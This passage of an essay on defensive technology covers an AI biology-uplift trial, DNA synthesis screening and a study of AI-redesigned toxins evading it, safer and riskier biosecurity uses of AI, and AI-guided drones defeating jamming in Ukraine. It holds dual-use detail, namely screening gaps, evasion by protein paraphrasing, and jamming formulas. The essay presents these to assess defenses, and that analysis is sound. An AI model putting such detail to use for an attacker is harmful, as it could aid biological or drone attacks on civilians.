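Those percentages amount to about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, adds that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps. The steps weren't independent, because the same people did them all and anyone who fell behind early had less time later. Chance alone could therefore produce a result that lopsided more often than the roughly once in 7,000 trials expected if the steps were independent. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

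AI helped much more with work at a computer. In Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift*, novices with AI consistently outperformed novices limited to internet search, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a biologist's comparison of the two studies, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to measure this risk. Together, the studies suggest that mid-2025 models could supply a lot of the knowledge but little of the practical skill, such as keeping cells alive or noticing that a step has gone wrong.

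Newer models have had more than a year to improve on this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April statement from London in which an international group of experts warned that frontier models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Anthropic has two thresholds for this danger, a lower one concerning help with known weapons and a higher one concerning new weapons. By September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Repeating the laboratory trial with these models would be very valuable, because nothing else tests whether the practical barrier still holds.

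The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few people may want to carry out a biological attack. An attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and takes months of patience that most disturbed individuals don't have. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he thinks the risk over several years, with millions of people able to try, is too high to rely on their lack of interest.

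### Defenses that don't need to know the germ

The attacker's head start matters most for defenses that begin after the attack. Some protections can be in place beforehand and work against almost any airborne germ. Buildings can filter their air or use far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs and appears to be safe around people. Hospitals can stock good masks. Amodei lists air purification, protective equipment and early detection among defenses worth developing, although he thinks expectations should be limited.

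A simple model shows what clean air could do. Suppose that each infected person infects R others, and that this takes five days. If there are N₀ infections at the start, the number of new infections t days later is roughly

$$N(t) = N_0 \times R^{t/5}$$

Suppose each infected person infects an average of three others in ordinary air (R = 3). If 70% of infections happen in buildings that could have clean air, and clean air prevents 60% of those, it prevents 42% of all infections and R falls to 1.74.

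| | Ordinary air (R = 3) | Cleaned air (R = 1.74) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for new infections to grow from 1,000 to 1 million | 31 days | 62 days |
| Time gained by noticing the outbreak at 1,000 instead of 10,000 | 10 days | 21 days |
| Share of remaining infections that other measures must prevent to stop the growth | 67% | 43% |

Clean air would double the time people have to respond to this outbreak, but it would not stop it. If people did nothing else, the outbreak could still grow from 1,000 to about 65 million new infections in 100 days. Clean air also makes early detection twice as valuable, because a small outbreak takes twice as long to become a large one. The model leaves out any change in people's behavior, and its results give little reassurance about germs that spread through food or touch.

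Vaccines can also be in place before an attack, if somebody has guessed the germ correctly. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance (pt 1)* presents this as part of the best case for aiming at defense in general, on the grounds that controlling every machine that can make DNA is hard, but a pandemic is much harder to start in a population with vaccines and treatments readily available. This holds only for germs that the vaccines cover.

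Cleaning the air in buildings is an attractive defense mainly because it gives an attacker almost nothing to copy. AI plays a limited part in it. A model may help engineers design a cheaper lamp or filter, but most of the work is buying and installing the equipment.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists can now buy a gene from a company instead of extracting it from an organism. They send the gene's sequence of chemical letters, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. An attacker who used this service would have to get past synthesis screening, in which the company checks both the order and the customer for signs of danger.

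Software checks the order by comparing each stretch of the requested sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), under the US government's 2024 rules the software examined every 200-letter window of the order, and the company could exempt sequences that came from a dangerous organism but posed no known risk themselves. That exemption is useful because a deadly bacterium shares many of its everyday genes with harmless relatives.

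If the software flags an order, a biologist examines the match and the company finds out more about the customer. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes guidance under which companies check that anyone who would receive a sequence of concern is legitimate and keep records of the transfer. The same applies to buyers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Someone with no laboratory who orders to a home address will find it harder to explain why they need part of a dangerous virus than a vaccine researcher at a known institute will.

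Nearly all flags are false alarms, as with the classifiers on AI models. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 2% of the harmless ones, and a biologist paid $100 an hour spends half an hour reviewing each flag. The company would spend $100,000 a year on false alarms, or a dollar per order. If stricter software flagged 6%, the cost would be three dollars per order. These sums are modest, but false alarms also delay customers' DNA, and a reviewer who has cleared thousands of flags without finding one attacker may stop looking closely.

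Screening is probably still good value for money. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a UK analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect something similar in the United States. Any such figure must depend on a guess about how often people would attempt an attack without screening, so the exact ratio deserves little trust.

Screening is one of the most purely protective defenses, because an attacker can't make anything with a copy of the software. The parts worth guarding are the reference list and the exact settings, which could help someone predict what a company would notice. Screening also happens when a digital design becomes a physical thing, so it works against attackers no matter which AI model they used, including open-weight models.

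### Proteins that AI has rewritten

Screening by comparison has a weakness if AI can write sequences that look unlike the old ones. Tools for designing proteins can change many of a protein's building blocks while trying to keep its shape, much as a writer can paraphrase a sentence without changing its meaning. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began to worry in 2023 about what would happen if somebody did this to a toxin.

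In a confidential two-year project led by Microsoft, a team used openly available design software to generate tens of thousands of variants of dangerous proteins and ran them through the screening tools that DNA companies use. The team worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, reports that the tools recognized nearly all of the natural versions but could not reliably detect the redesigned ones.

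After the researchers worked with the tools' makers on updates, the tools caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to still work like the original. No one knows how dangerous the other 3% would be. A redesigned protein that looks right on a computer may not fold properly or may do nothing, and testing that would mean making a toxin.

Events happened in the order that differential technology development recommends. A friendly team found the weakness, kept it secret while others fixed it, and published only after companies had the patches. It helped that only a few toolmakers had to change their software. The team also arranged to release its sensitive data only to people vetted by an independent biosecurity organization. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* gives the company's account of the project.

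The same thing will have to happen again as design tools improve. Marking what AI produces can make that easier. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes SynthID Bio, an early demonstration by Google DeepMind. It puts a watermark into AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, so that a DNA company can be more confident about where an order came from. A watermark can identify designs made with careful developers' tools, but a company can learn little from a missing one, because an attacker can use a tool that doesn't add it.

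### A screen with holes

Good screening software only helps if DNA suppliers use it. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad et al., 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants ordinary customers to still get their DNA cheaply and with little trouble.

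If 80% of companies screened orders and each caught 90% of the dangerous ones, a buyer who picked a company at random would be caught 72% of the time, but a buyer who knew which companies don't screen could order from one of them and never be caught. Sentinel Bio therefore also aims to keep outsiders unsure about which suppliers might let an order through.

Reporting suspicious DNA orders matters as much as refusing them. A buyer who tries three companies at random has a 63% chance that at least one fills the order, so refusals alone would mostly delay the buyer by a few days. But there is a 98% chance that at least one of the three flags the order, and if that company tells the police, the buyer will probably be exposed before they can use the DNA.

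On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that addresses both problems for part of the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 letters or more, and report flagged orders. Apart from limited offline use, a benchtop machine must run only jobs that an approved screener has authorized.

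An institution that violates the screening rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organizations, explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and check whether screeners meet them, instead of relying on suppliers' claims. Suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years. The rules take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

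Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but raised concerns, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the step from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that the rules bind only federally funded researchers, and that no supplier sees everything a customer buys from others. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the new controls don't cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can also alter organisms without ordering DNA.

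The largest gap is in sales to private buyers. A supplier that sells to both universities and private companies may decide to screen everybody, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would cover the whole market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in January by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. A House bill followed on August 31 and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is urging the next Congress to combine them.

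The bills have unusual supporters. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in June whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. It is easy for AI companies to ask for rules on somebody else's product, but these rules would apply to the DNA companies themselves. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to support a law, since it would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

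In the European Union, screening is not yet compulsory across the market. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would change this. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported progress on one part of the package in June, but The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures* reported in July 2026 that politicians and industry were still debating the draft. The UK has relied on guidance from October 2024, which tells companies how to screen but lets them decide whether to do it.

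Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American screening rules could spread the practice abroad faster than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep selling to the United States. This should work for large exporters, but a small company that sells only in its own country doesn't have that incentive, and an attacker needs only one such company.

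### Safer and riskier uses of AI in biology

*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that people should talk about how AI can expand biosecurity solutions at least as much as they talk about the threat. These uses of AI differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker. As with software tools, we can judge each one by asking what an attacker could do with a copy.

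**Surveillance by sequencing** is the safest option. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in wastewater, or in swabs from arriving travelers, and look for sequences that become more common week after week. This lets them detect a new germ as it spreads, without knowing in advance what to look for. AI can help sort the millions of fragments and pick out those that look engineered. The software is of little use to an attacker, who has neither the samples nor any need to find the outbreak. But wastewater is full of harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued, so this method also produces false alarms.

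**Attribution** means working out who made a germ. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a form of deterrence, since an attacker who expects to be identified has more to lose. It should deter governments more than someone who expects to die in the attack. There is some risk if an attacker gets a copy of an attribution tool, because a tool that recognizes a laboratory's habits could also help someone hide them.

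**Vaccine and antibody design** helps defenders more than attackers, but the tools are general. An antibody works by binding to a particular part of a virus, and software that designs a protein to do this can also design one that binds to something in the human body. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that AI can now design proteins that bind to human targets far better than natural ones do. An attacker would still have to produce and deliver such a protein, which cannot spread from person to person as a virus can. Defenders must run trials before they have a medicine, so the design tool speeds up only part of their work.

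**Models that predict a pathogen's properties** are the riskiest. Vaccine makers want to know which mutations will let a virus spread faster or escape immunity, so that they can have the next vaccine ready in time. An attacker could use the same predictions, and anyone with a copy of the model can get them. Evo 2's developers avoided this problem by leaving human viruses out of its training data, but that also ruled out the defensive use. A less drastic choice is for a health agency to run a service that only ranks variants already circulating, which is most of what vaccine makers need, and doesn't let outsiders ask about variants that don't exist.

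### Giving trusted biologists more

For the general public, the main safeguard is a classifier. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run one that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Amodei writes that it accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. He fears that companies will be tempted to remove their classifiers, since no law requires them to keep them and removing them brings a small price advantage.

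Like the cyber classifiers, the biology classifiers hinder defenders, such as people who work on vaccines. Anthropic again offers vetted access, and biomedical research organizations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions than the public Fable 5.2. Vetting should be easier in biology than in computer security, where a lone researcher with a laptop may do important work. A biologist who needs detailed help with a dangerous virus almost always belongs to an institution with a laboratory, a safety officer and a record of what it studies.

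OpenAI has gone further in directing its models at defense. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences that reasons better about genes, proteins and disease than its general models. A month later it added a program for defensive work, which OpenAI presents as defensive acceleration in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI pays for selected developers' use of the model and helps them launch what they build. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that US government agencies can also use the model.

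OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* tries to favor defense through both access and applications, without addressing whether the model itself is defensive. It invites work on epidemic modeling, surveillance, protections other than drugs, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. The first three would give an attacker very little help, so OpenAI could grant access for them more freely and reserve its strictest vetting for medical countermeasures. Free access may matter more to a health department than to a vaccine company, which can pay for its own. But a health department with nobody to build the application would have little use for that access, just as a hospital without a security team would have little use for AI security tools.

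At launch the program had aims and partners but no results. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes the main aim as helping researchers get from a hypothesis to an experiment faster, which is useful but doesn't address the trials and manufacturing that took most of 2020. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, the company's wider plan, also includes detecting threats sooner, a benefit that would be easier to measure. OpenAI's partners could run their systems on samples from a past outbreak and count how many days earlier the systems would have raised the alarm. In an outbreak where each person infects three others every five days, an alarm ten days earlier would come when there were one-ninth as many new infections.

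## Does jamming still stop drones that steer themselves?

Jamming now does little against a drone that has already locked onto its target, though it still stops many that haven't. Clean air works against airborne germs that nobody has designed yet, and jamming once seemed similarly general against small drones because nearly all of them depended on radio. It also looks purely protective, since a jammer can't hit anyone. But in Ukraine, both armies responded to heavy jamming with drones that can do without radio, at least for the final approach.

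### What a jammer disrupts

A jammer transmits noise strong enough to drown out the signals that a drone needs.

- **The control link** carries the operator's commands. A drone that loses it may hover, fly home or land, depending on its programming, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026).
- **The video link** carries the camera's picture back to the operator. A jammer can only disrupt a receiver, as the textbook *EW 102* explains, so it has to overpower this signal at the ground station, which may be kilometers away.
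- **Satellite navigation** tells the drone where it is. The signals travel about 20,000 kilometers and arrive very faint. Perotoni, Gaspar and Campos (2025), in *Electronic Global Positioning System Jammer Using Software Defined Radios*, blocked reception within about 29 meters using a $1,300 radio with an output of roughly 0.03 watts.

The jamming-to-signal ratio is how strongly a receiver picks up the jammer compared with the signal it wants. Inverting a formula in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* gives

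$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J G_J}{P_T G_T} \times \left(\frac{R_T}{R_J}\right)^2$$

Here P is the power of the jammer (J) or the controller's transmitter (T), G is how strongly its antenna focuses that power toward the drone, and R is its distance from the drone. Suppose a 10-watt jammer is 500 meters from a drone whose 1-watt controller is 5 kilometers away, and G is the same for both. The jammer has 10 times the power and is 10 times closer, so the drone receives its signal 10 × 10², or 1,000, times more strongly than the controller's.

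Operators can reduce this advantage by frequency hopping, in which the controller and the drone switch channels in a secret order. Anyone jamming the link without knowing the order has to spread their power over all the channels.

| What the jammer attacks | Jamming-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|
| Control link on one known channel | 1,000 |
| Control link that hops among 100 channels | 10 |
| 1-watt video link, jammed from 5 km away | 10 |

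A ratio of 10 is enough to break some links but not those built to withstand interference. The formula also assumes a clear line of sight, which is rare near the ground.

### How drone makers got around it

Jamming was very effective at first. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with jamming a major cause. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units' hit rates had fallen to 30–50%, and new pilots' to as little as 10%. The official called jamming the main problem, according to the Christian Science Monitor.

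The simplest response to jamming was to change frequencies. In 2023 operators mostly used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. Covering that range takes many more jammers, and neither army has enough to protect the whole front.

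Operators can also avoid radio by connecting the drone to a hair-thin glass fiber, which unwinds behind it and carries commands and video. A Ukrainian radio expert documented the first Russian drones of this kind in March 2024, and Ukraine copied them a week later. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022, when 500 meters of fiber cost $1,000, which was too expensive for wide use.

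Russia then expanded production faster. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber optic drone production* (2025) quotes a Russian manufacturer who put the country's output at more than 50,000 a month. Axe's *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* (2026) reports that by August 2026, most of Russia's small first-person-view drones, which pilots fly through video goggles, used fiber. The Atlantic Council credits fiber-optic drones with helping to make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukraine withdrew in March 2025.

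The fiber spool is heavy, and the line catches on trees, so pilots have to fly slowly through woods, where soldiers have shot the drones down with shotguns. In January 2026 the drones' usual range was 15 to 25 kilometers, though crews have since reported 40 to 50.

A drone steered by onboard AI has no line to snag. The pilot flies it within sight of the target and marks the target on the video, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that such systems recognized targets from an average of 1 kilometer away in combat. Portable Russian jammers protected a radius of only 200 to 300 meters. The drone therefore no longer needs its pilot by the time it reaches the jammed area, and at 60 kilometers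 an hour it crosses the last 300 meters in 18 seconds.

A stronger jammer could cut the link before the pilot marks the target, but the power it needs grows with the square of the distance. Compared with jamming at 250 meters, equally strong jamming takes 16 times the power at 1 kilometer and 64 times at 2 kilometers, the longest recognition range in the CSIS study.

### How good are the figures?

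CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised drones' hit rates from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do what previously took eight or nine. An army could then pay several times as much for each drone and still save money.

These numbers come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, not from a controlled test. Manufacturers have an incentive to report high hit rates, and crews may save AI guidance for large targets such as tanks, which are easier to hit. The official who spoke to Reuters in July 2024 had already predicted a hit rate of about 80% for AI-guided drones, when few were in use. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that the software often still needs improvement and that results depend on battlefield conditions. But even an increase in the hit rate from 20% to 40% would halve the number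 of drones needed per hit.

AI guidance spread more slowly than its supporters hoped. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of all the drones it bought that year. Breaking Defense (2025) cited an estimate that Ukraine's military wanted AI in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. In November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder reported dozens of such systems, some installed in thousands of drones, which suggests a total well short of a million. Use has since grown. A defense source told Rozouvan (2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*) that Ukraine sent more than 10,000 Hornet attack drones against targets inside Russia in the three months to September 2026, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance.

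Drones on long flights also need to know where they are. Some can do this without satellite navigation by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). Jamming still works against some weapons that depend on satellite navigation. In November 2026, Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* linked to a report that a Ukrainian jamming system called Lima was making Russian missiles break apart in the air. But Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate that year despite Ukrainian jamming.

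Few drones are fully independent yet. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) concluded that nobody had fielded a drone that could do everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia's V2U came closest. On December 2, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Such drones have no control link for a jammer to cut, even if the jammer has a range of many kilometers.

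### Did jamming hasten the autonomy that defeats it?

Jamming gave both armies a reason to develop new technology quickly. Axe argues that Ukrainian jamming worked "too well" and forced Russian developers to innovate. Ukrainian developers turned to AI in 2023 to defeat Russian jamming, according to Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026).

Drone pilots would have wanted AI guidance even without jamming. Video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour travels 33 to 50 meters in that time. Terrain also blocks radio signals. Even over flat ground, the curve of the Earth cuts contact between an antenna 10 meters high and a drone one meter up at a distance of about 17 kilometers. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometers away without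 AI guidance. At that distance, the Earth's curve alone could have cut his radio link.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers. A single strike can take three to six people, and training someone to use autonomous features can take as little as 30 minutes. Some of the technology came from consumer products. The American company Skydio developed its object tracking in 2014 for drones that followed athletes.

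Jamming therefore probably brought AI guidance forward by only months or a few years. It may have had a larger effect on the adoption of fiber-optic control cables, which add weight and limit range. Without jamming, they would mainly have been useful inside buildings and in other places where radio fails.

The armies may still have been right to use their jammers. Suppose jamming stopped half of all drone attacks for 24 months but brought self-steering drones forward by 6 months. It would have prevented as much harm as a perfect defense lasting 12 months. The early arrival of self-steering drones would outweigh that benefit only if, during those 6 months, they added more than twice the monthly damage that drones would have done without jamming. But autonomous guidance can also spread to other wars and to terrorists, harming people other than the soldiers whom jamming protected.

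### What AI adds to defense

Drones that are controlled through a fiber-optic cable, or that steer themselves without transmitting, are harder to find as well as harder to jam. Many detection systems pick up a drone's radio signals, and AI can help identify the type of drone from its pattern of transmissions. If the drone transmits nothing, defenders have to use other sensors.

AI can learn to tell a drone's engine from a motorcycle's in microphone recordings. Ukraine feeds data from acoustic sensors into Delta, the software its forces use to share information about the battlefield. But sound takes about 9 seconds to travel 3 kilometers, and a jet-powered drone flying at 650 kilometers an hour covers another 1.6 kilometers in that time. Radar gives faster and longer warning, but small plastic drones reflect little of its signal and can look like birds. Software can tell many of these drones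 from birds by how they move and by the flicker of their propellers in the radar signal.

AI can also make jamming more efficient by recognizing how a link works and adapting its signal to it, instead of sweeping noise across every channel. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) describes an early jammer designed around particular drone protocols. At the same power, it reached 2.4 times as far as a sweeping jammer against one control system and 5.7 times as far against another. A sweeping jammer would need about 32 times the power to match the longer reach. But this too works only if the drone is using a link.

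Interceptor drones work against silent drones because they fly into them or explode nearby. Molloy reports that an interceptor costs $1,000 to $5,000, while an air defense missile can cost hundreds of thousands or millions. Russia's propeller-driven Shahed attack drones cost about $35,000 each. If a $3,000 interceptor succeeds a third of the time, destroying a Shahed costs $9,000 on average, not counting radar and crew. The defender then spends less than the attacker, whereas a $4 million missile costs more than 100 times as much as the drone it destroys.

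Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and one of its brigades says interceptors now account for a third of the Russian air targets destroyed over the country. Human pilots still fly most of them. In June, Varenikova (2026) reported in The New York Times that Ukraine had made only "dozens" of AI-assisted interceptions since the previous November, with the software guiding the final approach.

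Russia responded with new jet-powered drones that are much faster than many interceptors, such as the AI-guided Surveyor, which reaches about 282 kilometers an hour (DroneLife, 2026). Destroying a jet-powered drone costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026).

Ukraine has adapted quickly nonetheless. It shot down 55% of the jet-powered drones in September 2026, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). Its commander-in-chief told reporters that the figure had reached 80% by December 6 (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If both figures are right, Russia now has to launch 2.25 times as many drones to get the same number through. Both figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to present its defenses favorably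 and may have changed its methods.

Interceptors also put pressure on Russia's budget. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) points out that the new drones lack the main advantage of the earlier ones, their low price. A defense that forces attackers to buy a more expensive weapon can be worthwhile even if they find a way to get past it.

Interceptors that depend on a remote pilot, like other radio-controlled drones, can fail when their connection is disrupted. Kryzhanivska reports that in November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a military satellite service from SpaceX, caused every Ukrainian mission using it to fail, including interceptions. Onboard guidance would make interceptors less vulnerable to such disruptions, as it does for attack drones. It would also make Ukraine's air defense less dependent on one company's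 decisions.

### The same tools in an attack

Like Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles in 1973, anti-drone defenses can protect an invading army. Interceptors that destroy reconnaissance drones make it harder for the defender to see an assault coming. Jammers can also protect attacking aircraft. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukrainian heavy bomber drones carry jammers to block Russian interceptors, and Russia has responded with interceptors controlled through fiber-optic cables, which can't be jammed. These unjammable drones defend soldiers on the ground against a bomber that relies on jamming for protection.

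The guidance software is similarly flexible, because interceptors and attack drones both have to pick out a target on video, track it and steer toward it. The American company Perennial Autonomy makes both the Merops interceptor system, which launches the Surveyor, and the Hornet attack drones that Ukraine used against Russia. UAS Vision's *Perennial Autonomy Gets $500 Million Pentagon Contract for Advanced C-UAS Systems* reports that a Pentagon contract worth up to $500 million for counter-drone equipment includes the Hornet. A budget for drone defense can therefore pay for a strike weapon, although Janes (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had not yet ordered anything under the contract.

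The Hornet, an aircraft made by the European company Destinus, is an even clearer example. UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities* describes it as an interceptor. But Shield AI, which supplied the aircraft's AI pilot, calls it a testbed for a large cruise missile in *Powered by Hivemind*, and says that adding its software to an existing weapon takes only weeks.

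Developers can still make interceptors less useful for attack. They could train the software to recognize only aircraft, but adding trucks might not take long, since CSIS found that Ukrainian companies need only small datasets to train such models. Encryption makes the software harder to copy, and one widely used Ukrainian targeting system requires a PIN before each mission, which hinders anyone who captures the drone. Physical limits are harder to remove. Surveyor's range is about 5 to 20 kilometers, while Perennial Autonomy's Hornet can fly more than 200. A short-range interceptor fixed to a power station would protect the station but be of little use to an invading army.

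### Protecting civilians

Many drones that cause alarm at airports and prisons are ordinary consumer models, and jamming still works well against those that rely on radio. But it also affects other people. Drones often share frequencies with Wi-Fi, and a satellite-navigation jammer can interfere with phones, ambulances and aircraft. In 2012 a driver near Newark airport used a jammer to hide his truck's location from his employer and disrupted a satellite-based landing system. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to the Estonian city of Tartu for a month after interference with satellite navigation forced two planes to turn back. A jammed drone may also fall on a crowd or continue along a preprogrammed route.

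American law forbids private citizens and businesses from operating jammers. Shooting down a drone can also be a federal crime, because the law treats it as an aircraft. Congress has made exceptions for the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security in certain circumstances. In December 2025 the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defense law, extended some of these powers to state and local police and prison agencies whose officers have completed federal training. It did not extend them to private companies, so staff at a stadium or hospital who see a threatening drone still have to call someone with the authority to stop it.

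In Europe, each national government decides who may use force against a drone, and governments generally reserve jamming for the state. France bans jammers except for purposes such as defense, public order and the justice system. In Britain, deliberate radio interference is an offense, but police can obtain authorization to use it against drones involved in certain crimes. Lithuania's parliament voted in September 2025 to let the army shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace.

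These limits protect the public from careless jamming, but they delay the response. A drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour covers 2 kilometers in two minutes, and a trained officer may take longer than that to arrive. A hospital can prepare by putting nets over its generators and strong film on its windows. These need no special authority over the airspace, and they work the same whether a pilot or a computer is steering the drone.

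## What have funders and governments done to favor defensive AI?

Since 2024, AI companies, philanthropists and governments have committed more than a billion dollars to defensive uses of AI, mostly as free or discounted use of AI models. Few of these programs have published results. Without such funding, the market supplies too little of the defensive work that mostly protects people who don't pay for it. A hospital can buy its own nets and window film, but a volunteer who repairs an open-source library protects every hospital that uses it and usually earns nothing.

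### Ways to pay for defense

| Tool | How it can favor defense | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed | £20 million from ARIA, a British research agency, for software with proven security |
| Prize | Pays for a result, whoever achieves it | $4 million for the winner of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge |
| Startup program | Helps people found companies that might not otherwise exist | Entrepreneur First's 2024 group in London |
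| Investment | Gives a company money in return for a share of it | $250,000 for each company Entrepreneur First backs |
| Procurement | Makes the government a customer | The Pentagon's counter-drone contract with Perennial Autonomy |
| Purchase commitment | Promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet | No prominent example |
| Liability | Makes people pay for harm they could have prevented | California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 |

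A prize shifts the risk of failure from the funder, who bears it under a grant, to the contestants. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning $4 million would win $400,000 on average, but it has to pay its engineers before any prize is awarded. DARPA reduced this problem by giving seven small companies up to $1 million each to compete. Its contest also produced unusually clear results, because the organizers had planted the flaws and could count how many the systems found and patched.

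Purchase commitments have worked for vaccines. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised to spend $1.5 billion on new pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, so manufacturers knew they would have a market. A similar promise could create demand for a very secure firewall that small hospitals could afford. The funder would have to describe the firewall in advance, precisely enough to know whether a company had built it.

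Liability rules need almost no budget. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable for hijacked equipment would create customers for defenses that others have developed. He also mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising, which could encourage defenses against manipulation.

### The main programs

Buterin pays for some d/acc work personally. On January 30, 2026, he withdrew 16,384 ether, the Ethereum network's currency, then worth about $45 million. He planned to spend it over several years on secure, open-source software and hardware. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin ETH sales hit $35 million, exceeding planned 16,384 ETH allocation* reports that by late February he had sold 5% more than that amount of ether, but for only about $35 million because the price had fallen. The sales don't show which projects got the money. Buterin also supports work against pandemics through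 a fund called Balvi, and says several of its grantees have built successful businesses on open-source technology.

Entrepreneur First brings would-be founders together and invests in the companies they start. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, its co-founder Clifford (2024) announced a small London group for people building defensive technology. Founders received living expenses for 12 weeks. Entrepreneur First could then invest $125,000 for 8% of a company, plus another $125,000 that would later convert into shares. Microsoft offered the group cloud computing credits.

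There seems to be no public evaluation of what these companies achieved. Investors normally measure success by a company's value, which can rise even if the company doesn't reduce any risk. Venture investment also works best for defenses that somebody will buy, so it does little to help volunteers who maintain open-source libraries.

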